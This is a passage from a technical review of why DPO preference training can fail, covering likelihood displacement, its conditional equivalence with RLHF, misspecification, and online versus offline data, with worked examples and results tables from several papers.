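| Rejected answer starts out rare | 80.0% → 88.7% | 15.0% → 8.7% | 4.9% → 2.6% | 0.10% → 0.02% |
| Rejected answer starts out common | 50.0% → 71.7% | 7.0% → 6.5% | 3.0% → 2.7% | 40.0% → 19.1% |

In the second case, the favourite's added probability comes mostly from the rejected answer, which is roughly what the developer wants. In the first case, the rejected answer has almost no probability to lose, so the favourite's gain comes from two answers that nobody meant to penalise. If one of those was the good answer, it has lost almost half its probability. If the favourite was the unwanted behaviour, the update has made it more frequent.

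DPO also pushes the probability of the chosen response up, which partly counteracts the squeeze. Where both responses follow the same preceding text, the two side effects cancel exactly, which is why a model with separate scores had no such problem in the first example. Once the responses diverge, the model computes its scores from two different texts, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In experiments on language models, Ren and Sutherland found that the lost probability moved to the text the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. The effect grew stronger with longer training.

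This matters for removing unwanted behaviours, because training against responses the model would hardly ever write can lower the loss while making its existing behaviour more likely.

Whether this is a flaw of DPO is partly a matter of definition. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model already gives a low probability. DPO's built-in weight doesn't damp the gradient enough in such cases, and the paper attributes squeezing to this unregulated gradient, not to an inherent flaw in preference optimisation. Other DPO-like methods might therefore avoid the problem. Adding stronger damping would mean changing the DPO loss, while easy negatives could be removed from the data without changing it.

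### The argument that DPO turns into mere suppression

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) makes the most explicit claim that DPO is structurally limited. The title refers to three expected effects of DPO training: the likelihood of the rejected response drops drastically, the loss degrades into suppressing that response without making the chosen one more likely, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset.

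Their derivation asks how steeply the loss changes with the probability of each response. The slope for the rejected response is larger than the slope for the chosen one by a factor of

π(chosen) / π(rejected)

If the chosen response is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to changes in the rejected response's probability as to changes in the chosen one's. When β is below 1 and the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss's sensitivity to that probability grows without limit, while its sensitivity to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops raising the chosen response's probability. That probability then tends to fall along with the rejected response's, because the two responses share many tokens.

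The derivation is weaker than it looks. Training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that produce the scores. The gradient formula shows that DPO's gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal in size, and that both shrink as the margin grows. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are on the same scale for both responses. It maintains that the effects still appear when a model writes a whole sequence, but the exploding slope doesn't prove that they do.

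The same problem affects their argument that reward models are free from these effects. They show that a reward model's gradients are balanced with respect to its rewards. But DPO's gradients are also balanced with respect to its implicit reward, which is β times the log-probability relative to the reference model.

The experiments are better evidence than the derivation. Yan and colleagues built a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 responses, of which 4 were chosen, 4 were rejected and 2 never appeared in a pair. Early in training, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen responses lost probability too, and the 2 unseen responses gained it. Yan and colleagues say the toy model exaggerates the effects on purpose. It trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, whereas DPO on a language model often makes one pass over its data.

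They also trained two language models, Baichuan2 13B and 33B, on mathematics problems. In four versions of the dataset, the chosen and rejected solutions came either from Baichuan2 33B or from outside sources. GPT-4 graded the results, and the table shows the share of answers that got full marks.

| Source of the solutions | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
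| Both from Baichuan2 | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen from outside | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Rejected from outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both from outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results fit the theory well, since outside solutions start out less probable and their probability can collapse sooner. The 33B results fit it less well, because the model trained entirely on outside solutions improved and came second. The best result in the table came from changing only the pairs, which points to a data problem and is evidence against the paper's description of these effects as fundamental limitations of DPO.

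Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on writing Chinese poems and advertising slogans. PPO scored higher on most measures. For following the required tone pattern, for example, PPO scored 0.82 and DPO 0.75, both well above the untrained model's 0.60. They attribute PPO's advantage largely to the fact that it avoids the three effects. However, PPO also learns from new answers it generates during training, which could explain its lead just as well.

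### What the remedies reveal

A remedy that works can reveal the cause of a failure, provided it changes only one thing. Razin and colleagues tried three remedies in the refusal experiment. The middle columns of the table give the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

| Training | What changed | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
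| DPO with an SFT term | loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | data and learning rate | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| Only the least similar pairs | data | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

The SFT term rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. In the example with three answers, adding a tenth of the chosen response's negative log-probability makes the total loss 0.74 before training, 0.67 for the intended result and 0.88 for the unintended one. DPO alone scored the two results equally, but with the SFT term the unintended one is worse than no training. This supports the view that the failure is structural, because the SFT term adds an incentive that the DPO loss lacks.

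But changing the data also fixed the failure. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores and trained with the same DPO loss, β and learning rate, and refusals increased. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept comparisons that concerned refusing. The refusal failure was therefore a data problem, since the same loss worked on better pairs.

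Part of the benefit could come from training less, rather than from which pairs the filter kept. The full training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18. One pass over 18 pairs in batches of 32 is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set. The method also stopped working when the filter kept more than 15% of the pairs, which would be expected under either explanation. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would distinguish them. However, the earlier test on equal groups of 512 pairs showed that similarity affects displacement when the amount of training is the same, and shorter training alone is unlikely to raise refusals above their starting level.

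The filtered runs also show that a drop in the chosen response's probability is a poor measure of harm. The chosen refusals became much less likely, yet the models refused more often, presumably because other refusals became more likely. Judging the remedies by the log-probability of the chosen response would have favoured the SFT term, which did less for safety.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more targeted change to the loss. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the trained model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does, and otherwise leaves the DPO loss unchanged. With a penalty weight of 1, the unintended result in the example would have a loss of 0.735, higher than before training, while the intended result would stay at 0.644. If DPO-Positive succeeds where DPO fails on the same pairs, that is evidence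 for a structural limit, although better pairs might also have fixed the problem.

It protects only the chosen response, so a bad answer can still become more likely. Suppose "No" stays at 60%, "Never" falls from 30% to 3% and "Yes" rises from 10% to 37%. There is no penalty and the margin has grown to 2.3, even though the bad answer is almost four times as likely as before. An SFT term would reward raising "No" further, but it wouldn't specifically penalise "Yes" either.

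Yan and colleagues also tried giving the chosen and rejected responses separate values of β. This changes the loss itself and is more than tuning, because with unequal values the loss no longer depends on the margin alone. Lowering the rejected response's β makes that response's probability fall more slowly. On mathematics, the method beat DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SLiC. On poems, however, performance stopped improving once the rejected response's β went below about 0.08, with the other fixed at 0.1. Yan and colleagues think that too low a value makes the method close to SFT, which learns little from the comparison between responses.

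The remedy for the squeezing effect in Ren's thesis is to train the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones during SFT, before DPO begins. DPO then pushes down responses that have become reasonably probable, as in the second case of the squeezing table, and does less damage to the rest. The loss and the preference pairs stay the same, but the new SFT data change the starting point and the reference model. If the method works, it therefore supports the view that DPO fails when its data don't match the model. The drawback for safety training is that the developer must first teach the model the answers it should avoid, and would then need to check that DPO removes them.

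Researchers are still looking for a loss that prevents displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model, and *ACPO* (2026) applies asymmetric constraints to counter displacement in vision-language models. To show that such a loss is necessary, and not just convenient, an experiment would have to compare it with ordinary DPO on well-separated pairs and at tuned settings.

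### Displacement in reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning can have the same problem, because it also lowers the probability of bad answers. Ren's thesis describes "lazy likelihood displacement" in GRPO, in which correct answers gain little probability from an update or lose some. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem often contains many correct steps, and GRPO gives every token in it the same negative advantage. Penalising those steps can also make correct solutions that contain them less likely.

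The remedy in the thesis is to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most reduce the probability of right answers, and to leave those tokens unpenalised. This raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models, a newer family than those in the DPO experiments above. Like the SFT term for DPO, the remedy changes how the method computes its updates. The improvement suggests that fresh answers alone don't prevent displacement.

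Sampling new answers during training does limit how long the damage can last. In the example with three answers, a model that had shifted to "Yes" would give that answer in about 88% of its next samples, where a reward could penalise it. A fixed DPO dataset with only "No" and "Never" has no pair that penalises "Yes", however common it becomes.

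## When DPO stops being equivalent to reinforcement learning

Likelihood displacement arises during training. A second structural argument is that DPO can arrive at a different model from RLHF even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective by algebra, but the two methods are equivalent only under assumptions that real models can break.

### A minimal loss with the wrong answer

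Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs an assumption nobody had stated. In every pair, the best model under the RLHF objective must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. To see when this fails, define a model's gap for a pair as log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). The gap is positive if the model prefers the chosen response, and the DPO margin is the change in the gap since the start of training. The formula for the optimal model then gives

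gap of the optimal model = gap of the reference model + ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / β

The assumption fails if the reference model prefers the rejected response so strongly that the second term can't make up for it.

This can easily happen when a developer wants to remove a strong habit. Suppose a model praises a weak essay 99.99% of the time and criticises it 0.01% of the time, but three in four raters prefer the criticism. The reference model's gap is −9.2, and the reward difference is log 3, or about 1.1. The table shows what perfect training on many raters' votes would produce.

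| β | Margin after training | Gap after training | Share of answers that criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | +1.8 | 85.5% |
| 0.05 | 22.0 | +12.8 | over 99.99% |

In every row the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.562, the lowest value it can reach when one rater in four disagrees. But at β = 0.5 the model still praises almost every weak essay. The assumption holds only for β below about 0.12.

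RLHF has the same problem, because the optimum in the table is also RLHF's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but argue that the fault is easier to find in RLHF, where a developer can lower β or improve the reward model, and that DPO's loss curve doesn't show it. But a developer can also lower β in DPO, and can detect the fault in either method by sampling answers.

They also claim to prove that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the assumption fails. The table is a counterexample, since the two methods agree in all four rows, including the two where the assumption fails. The proof starts from the RLHF-optimal model, makes the chosen response slightly more likely and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step holds only if every vote on the pair favours the chosen response. With unanimous votes, a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss, so training has no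 natural end point. The proof therefore shows that unanimous votes can make DPO and RLHF diverge, whatever the reference model prefers.

The practical warning is still sound. Many datasets record a single vote per pair, so DPO keeps pushing the gap in the right direction until training saturates. Yang and colleagues argue that pairs can get stuck with a gap that has improved but is still negative. The severity depends on β and on the reference model's gap. In the essay example at β = 0.1, the gradient weight starts at 0.5 and is still 0.28 when the gap reaches zero, so training should continue past that point. If the gap started at −47, which is realistic for long responses, the weight at zero would be only 0.009 and training would be almost saturated. With the same starting gap and β = 0.01, the weight would be 0.38. A lower β can therefore prevent this failure, and a higher learning rate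 or more passes may also help, but early stopping would make it worse.

The team measured the gaps of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and found that 45.5% of the pairs broke the assumption at β = 0.1. The average reward difference was only 0.02, which would mean that raters preferred the chosen response 50.5% of the time. That seems too low, so the rewards may be on the wrong scale. But the gaps vary so much (their standard deviation is 47) that, if they roughly follow a bell curve, more than a third of the pairs would still break the assumption with a reward difference of 1.1. Many of these violations may be harmless, because a negative gap can just mean that the rejected response is shorter.

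### Raising the target margin

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts an offset inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · margin − offset ), with offset = γ · ( 1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected) )

The offset raises the margin at which the gradient shrinks. In the essay example at β = 0.5, any offset above 3.5 would make criticism the more likely answer. The constant γ sets the strength of the correction, and the offset is larger for responses that are improbable under the reference model.

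Taken literally, the formula would give enormous offsets for whole responses. If a response has a log-probability of −60, 1/π_ref is about 10²⁶, and the gradient weight would stay at 1 throughout training. Changing γ slightly would then make no difference, but in the experiments, raising γ from 0.15 to 0.20 lifted a win rate from 26% to 33%. So the code probably rescales the probabilities somehow.

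On the original Llama model, CPO had a modest advantage over DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On ArenaHard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The team then deliberately worsened the reference model by training it to reproduce rejected responses from part of the dataset, and ran both methods on the remaining pairs. The table gives the resulting length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They aren't comparable with the figures above because a newer judge model scored these runs.

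| Data used to worsen the reference model | Pairs that break the assumption | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of pairs whose gap had improved but was still negative. This share rose early in training under both methods, then dropped quickly under CPO, while under DPO many pairs stayed just below zero. This is direct evidence that the predicted stalling occurs in a real language model, although the experiment did not target any particular habit.

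Another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation for CPO's success. They replaced every negative reference gap with zero and otherwise used the ordinary DPO loss, so a negative gap no longer counted as progress. If counting it had been the main problem, this version should have done nearly as well as CPO, but it reached 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with the original reference model. The team concludes that CPO's offset does more than prevent negative targets. The offset may help simply by keeping the gradient strong for longer, which a lower β would also do. The comparison includes only one DPO result for each reference model, so it can't rule this out. Until someone tries lower values of β on the same pairs, the failure looks more like a tuning problem than a structural limit.

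### Models that cannot represent the ideal answer

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the model can give every possible answer the exact probability the formula specifies. In practice, changing one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the consequences. An estimator is misspecified when the true solution is not among its possible solutions.

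The ideal result of DPO is provably the model whose implied preferences are closest to the raters' true preferences, with each comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can match all the preferences, the weighting doesn't change this result. Otherwise, DPO trades accuracy on rare comparisons for a better fit to common ones.

The example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so the model can't make both A and B more likely than C. One dataset contains 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair, and another contains 10 comparisons of each pair. In both datasets, the preferred answer is always the one with the higher reward.

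| Training | A | B (best) | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, mostly A against C | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the lopsided data, DPO raises the probability of A to match its many wins over C. This lowers the probability of B, because both depend on the same number. B, the best answer, becomes the least likely one, and the model is worse than before training. This is worse than displacement, because B loses probability to an answer that raters like less.

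Better settings can't fix this. The DPO loss in the example depends only on β times θ, so changing β changes how far θ moves but not its direction. At β = 10 the model hardly moves, and at β = 0.1 the probability of B falls to 0.03%. The first gradient step already goes the wrong way, so early stopping or a lower learning rate would only limit how far the model moves in that direction. Changing the data does help: with 5 comparisons of each of the other pairs, DPO moves in the right direction as long as there are no more than 18 comparisons of A with C. By the test used for other failures, this is a data problem, though an unusual one, because every label is fair and every pair is present. Gopalan says in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk about the paper, that in general there is no way to predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good or a bad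 outcome.

RLHF avoids the reversal if its reward model has learned the three rewards correctly. It then changes θ to raise the average reward of the model's own answers. Moving probability from A to B raises that average, so θ falls regardless of how often each comparison appeared in the data.

AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an extra adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset during training. In the example, θ = −0.5 at β = 1 gives A, B and C implicit rewards of −0.5, +0.5 and 0, up to a shared constant. Adding extra numbers of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The extra numbers account for the part of the reward that the model can't represent, so θ doesn't have to. A penalty keeps them from also absorbing the part that the model can learn. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only large values of β, which keep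 the model close to the reference model. It therefore doesn't cover removing a strong habit, which may need a small β.

The team also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When trained on some of the benchmark's own questions and tested on others, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The team also measured how often the models ranked the chosen response above the rejected one, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons.

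These gains don't prove misspecification was the cause. The extra numbers might also have helped by absorbing wrong labels, and the experiments include no RLHF model to show what the ideal result would be. A better test deliberately limited the models by training only some of their layers. AuxDPO's advantage was clear when very few parameters could change, as the theory predicts. But no experiment varied how often each kind of comparison appeared in a language model's training data, so only the three-answer example shows a preference reversing for that reason.

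It's also unclear how often this limit affects large models. Gopalan points out that even a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters can't set the probability of every possible response to every possible prompt independently. But DPO only has to fit the pairs in its dataset, and Yang and colleagues expect models with many more parameters than this requires to come close to the ideal solution. The limit is more likely to matter when a developer trains only a small set of added weights.

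### When each method comes out ahead

In RLHF, the reward model, the language model or both may be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out whether RLHF or DPO performs better in each case. It measures performance by average true reward minus the KL penalty, and at first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
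|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the ideal model** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO wins or ties |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF wins or ties | either can win |

A limited language model hurts DPO more than RLHF because DPO also uses that model to represent the reward. RLHF can learn the reward accurately in a separate model, then find the best policy the language model can represent. A limited reward model hurts only RLHF, since DPO doesn't train one.

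Shi and colleagues construct a case, with a limited language model and an accurate reward model, in which online DPO does no better than DPO on fixed pairs and both fall short of RLHF. Online DPO falls short even with a sampling method designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. This is stronger evidence for a structural limit than the three-answer example, because fresh answers don't help. Better optimisation can't help either, since the theorem assumes that DPO minimises its loss perfectly. The theorem leaves open whether early stopping could produce a better model by chance. Changing β would change the target for both methods, because β is part of the score. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

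RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward model being more capable than the language model. If the two have exactly the same limits, RLHF and ordinary DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both. However, Shi and colleagues expect the reward model to have the easier task, because it only has to score a finished answer, whereas a language model has to choose each word based on how the rest of the answer is likely to go.

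They tested these predictions by training GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, to give harmless answers. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole language model but only the last layers of the reward model, online DPO won. With both restrictions, online DPO won again, which the team attributes to an especially weak reward model. The results fit the theory, but they come from three runs per condition on a small, old model, with artificial limits on which layers were trained.

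Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies to support their theory, though not all of them fit it. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to PPO's weak reward model. But in that paper's sentiment experiment, DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward, which should at least have tied if optimisation were perfect. A more likely explanation is poor optimisation, which their theory doesn't account for.

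### Learning from a limited number of pairs

Even when the reward model and the policy can both represent what they need to, RLHF may learn more than DPO from the same number of preference pairs. Shi and colleagues consider two-token answers whose reward depends on only a few of the many features that describe the first token. Because so few features matter, a reward model can learn from fewer pairs. DPO can't benefit in the same way, because the best choice of first token also depends on how the reference model would continue, which can make every feature matter.

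If k of d features matter and there are n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k · log(d) / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first expression is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. Changing DPO's settings can't lower this limit on its error, because the limit holds for any way of estimating the DPO model from the pairs, but adding more pairs reduces the error.

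This theorem doesn't show that a practical reward model beats DPO. The smaller error requires a method that restricts the reward model to a few features, which is hard to compute at scale. A practical version has a weaker guarantee, with an error proportional to the square root of k · log(d) / n. The proof of DPO's limit applies only when n is at least about d², or a million pairs in this example. At that size, again ignoring constant factors, the practical version's guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's limit is 0.001.

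The experiments are more encouraging for RLHF. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO, and compared how well each learned the preferences. The reward model learned them better when pairs were scarce, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one. This comparison covers only the first stage of RLHF, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained on those rewards would give fewer harmful answers.

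## The view that the data are at fault, not the loss

The arguments about equivalence mostly concern how the DPO loss uses preference pairs. A third group of researchers blames the fixed pairs, which represent less and less of what the model writes as training changes it. If that is the problem, the same loss should do much better on fresh answers from the current model.

### What fixed pairs leave uncontrolled

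Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the problem through coverage, a concept from reinforcement learning that describes how well a dataset represents the answers a trained model might give. They assume that the reference model wrote the pairs. Global coverage then means that there is a constant C such that, for every answer and every model that training could produce,

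π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C

Local coverage requires this bound only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so its constant is never larger than C and can be much smaller. A language model assigns every text a nonzero probability, so C is finite in practice, but it can be huge. If the reference model gives an answer once in a billion samples and training could raise that answer's probability to 1, C is at least a billion.

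Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage. Their counterexample has three answers, of which the reference model gives only two. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each, and people like them equally, so the ideal model would do the same. If DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), is 0.05 too low for both A and B, the errors cancel in the margin and the loss doesn't change. But at β = 0.1, A and B each lose 39% of their probability, so the model gives the third answer 39% of the time. At β = 1, it would do so only 5% of the time.

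The same blind spot allows likelihood displacement. The theorem shows that DPO can have it even after learning the rewards on its pairs almost perfectly. It proves that such a bad solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

RLHF is safer because its KL penalty is averaged over the current model's own answers. The penalty would therefore rise sharply if the model began to give the third answer. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained model's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β, so local coverage is enough. RLHF then falls short of the best possible performance by at most an amount proportional to the local constant times the square root of the reward model's average squared error. The corresponding bound for DPO contains the global constant.

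This protection weakens as β falls. With R = 1, the limit on the KL divergence is 2 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1, and a model within the limit can still make some answers far more probable than the reference model does. Removing a strong habit may need a low β, where the protection is weakest.

In this argument, the fresh answers are needed only to measure how far the model has drifted, so nobody has to label them. Song and colleagues used this idea in HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), which trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current model's unlabelled answers. On summaries of forum posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO, averaged over three runs with GPT-4 as judge. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO.

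HyPO shows that fresh answers can help without new judgements. It doesn't show that the data are entirely at fault, because it also adds a term to the loss, and a higher β might have reduced the drift too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still reaches higher win rates on these summaries.

### Early tests with the same loss

A cleaner test keeps the loss and changes only where the answers come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used IPO, the DPO variant that steers the margin towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. For the offline runs, the team trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on these pairs. For the online runs, they trained a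 second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs and used it to label fresh answers.

At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, the online models generally had a higher win rate than the offline models, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team varied the learning rate, β and training length for those runs but used a single configuration for the online runs. However, that configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summarisation, one of the four tasks.

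Tang and colleagues then tested other explanations, including the idea that online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets and came close to the online result only on the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons. Light shuffling did not hurt the results, but heavy shuffling did. Since the pairs were the same each time, the advantage came from training the model on each answer while it was still likely to produce it.

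They also tested whether the offline responses were too poor by training offline on new pairs written by the finished online models. The result was only slightly better than the SFT model, even though much better models had written the pairs. Responses close to what the starting model would write helped more.

The team also couldn't explain the gap by how well the models ranked responses. Offline models ranked the fixed pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time and online models less than half the time, yet the online models wrote better answers. The gap also persisted in larger models and with a loss that doesn't compare responses. All the models were small by the standards of 2024, and the team scored them on prompts from the training set.

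Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared supervised, contrastive and on-policy methods on toy problems and full-scale language models in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They examined the effects of sampling from the current model and of lowering the probability of bad answers, which DPO does and supervised fine-tuning doesn't. They argue that either technique makes training mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates probability on a few good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. According to Song and colleagues, the study found that the two techniques have separate benefits and work best together, which favours using a contrastive loss like DPO's on answers sampled from the current model.

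### Updating the sampler more or less often

The most informative experiment is in Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trains one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers written by a second copy, the sampler, which receives the trained weights every s training steps. Online DPO sets s = 1, offline DPO never updates the sampler, and everything in between is called semi-online. Even the offline pairs therefore come from the model's own starting weights, not from a different model. Each task uses the same judge in all runs.

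For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and the team paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For chat requests, a reward model scored the answers, and the team paired the best with the worst. The team also trained models with GRPO on both tasks. In the table, the first three columns of scores give the percentage of problems solved. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-corrected win rates, with a version of GPT-4 as judge. The judge for the ArenaHard column is GPT-4o.

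| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new sampler every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, new sampler every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new sampler every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
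| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved roughly half as much as online DPO on all five measures. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on three of them, and on the other two it closed at least three quarters of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO. This is the strongest evidence for the data view, because the same loss fell behind reinforcement learning when trained on old answers but roughly matched it when trained on new ones.

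The sampler doesn't have to be fully up to date. On mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. On chat, updating it every 100 steps was too unstable. The chat task had only 1,000 prompts, used in batches of 32, so 100 steps meant about three passes through the prompts.

Once the answers were fresh, changing the loss made little difference. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues tried a version of the DPO loss that pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one, and also tried combining it with GRPO's loss. Neither changed the results much. Adding an SFT term, one of the remedies for likelihood displacement, didn't help either. They say this is because the log-probabilities of the chosen responses didn't fall substantially in their runs.

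The sampler was not the only difference between the runs. On mathematics, the online and semi-online DPO runs also replaced the reference model with newer copies, which lets the model move further at the same β, while offline DPO kept the original. But on chat every run kept the original reference model, and offline DPO still lagged just as far behind. Tuning is a bigger concern. All the DPO runs on a task used the same learning rate and β, but offline DPO may work best with different values, so a separate sweep could narrow the gap.

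Fresh answers also brought problems. In mathematics training with a fixed reference model, online DPO was prone to collapse into very short responses. Answers became much less varied during online training on mathematics, under both DPO and GRPO, and penalising this didn't reliably prevent it. Online DPO can't form a pair when all the answers to a prompt are right or all are wrong, and GRPO gets no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal, so less variety can leave fewer prompts to learn from.

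Online DPO can also damage abilities that the judge doesn't check. Training on chat alone lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3%.

### When other models' answers work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that a model's own answers can be worse training data than fixed pairs. They trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds, either on responses from UltraFeedback or on each model's own answers. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs, so label quality can't explain the difference. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

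| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT version) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback twice | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3 improved more throughout when trained on its own answers. Zephyr improved more with UltraFeedback at first, but after one round of that training, it improved more with its own answers. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback, though differences of a point or two may be chance.

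Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages, in which a model first needs diverse responses and later good ones. A simpler explanation is that a weak model rarely writes an answer worth reinforcing. Zephyr's answers were initially short. Their average length more than doubled after training on UltraFeedback, but grew by only about half after training on the model's own answers.

These results still support the view that the data matter, since the loss was the same throughout. But they contradict the stronger claim that fresh answers always solve the problem. If a model never produces the better answer, the developer may have to start with pairs from another source.

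### Fresh answers or a better judge

Online training usually adds a judge as well as fresh answers, and some of the benefit may come from the judge. In the Meta experiment, a judge outside the model evaluated each fresh answer, so the online runs received information that the offline runs did not. Tang and colleagues' judge, however, was a preference model trained only on pairs that the offline models also used. It couldn't add information to those pairs, so it is puzzling that online training did better.

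*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that much of the answer is to use an explicit preference model, like RLHF's reward model, instead of DPO's implicit one. The team trained both kinds of model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The explicit model was more accurate at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers.

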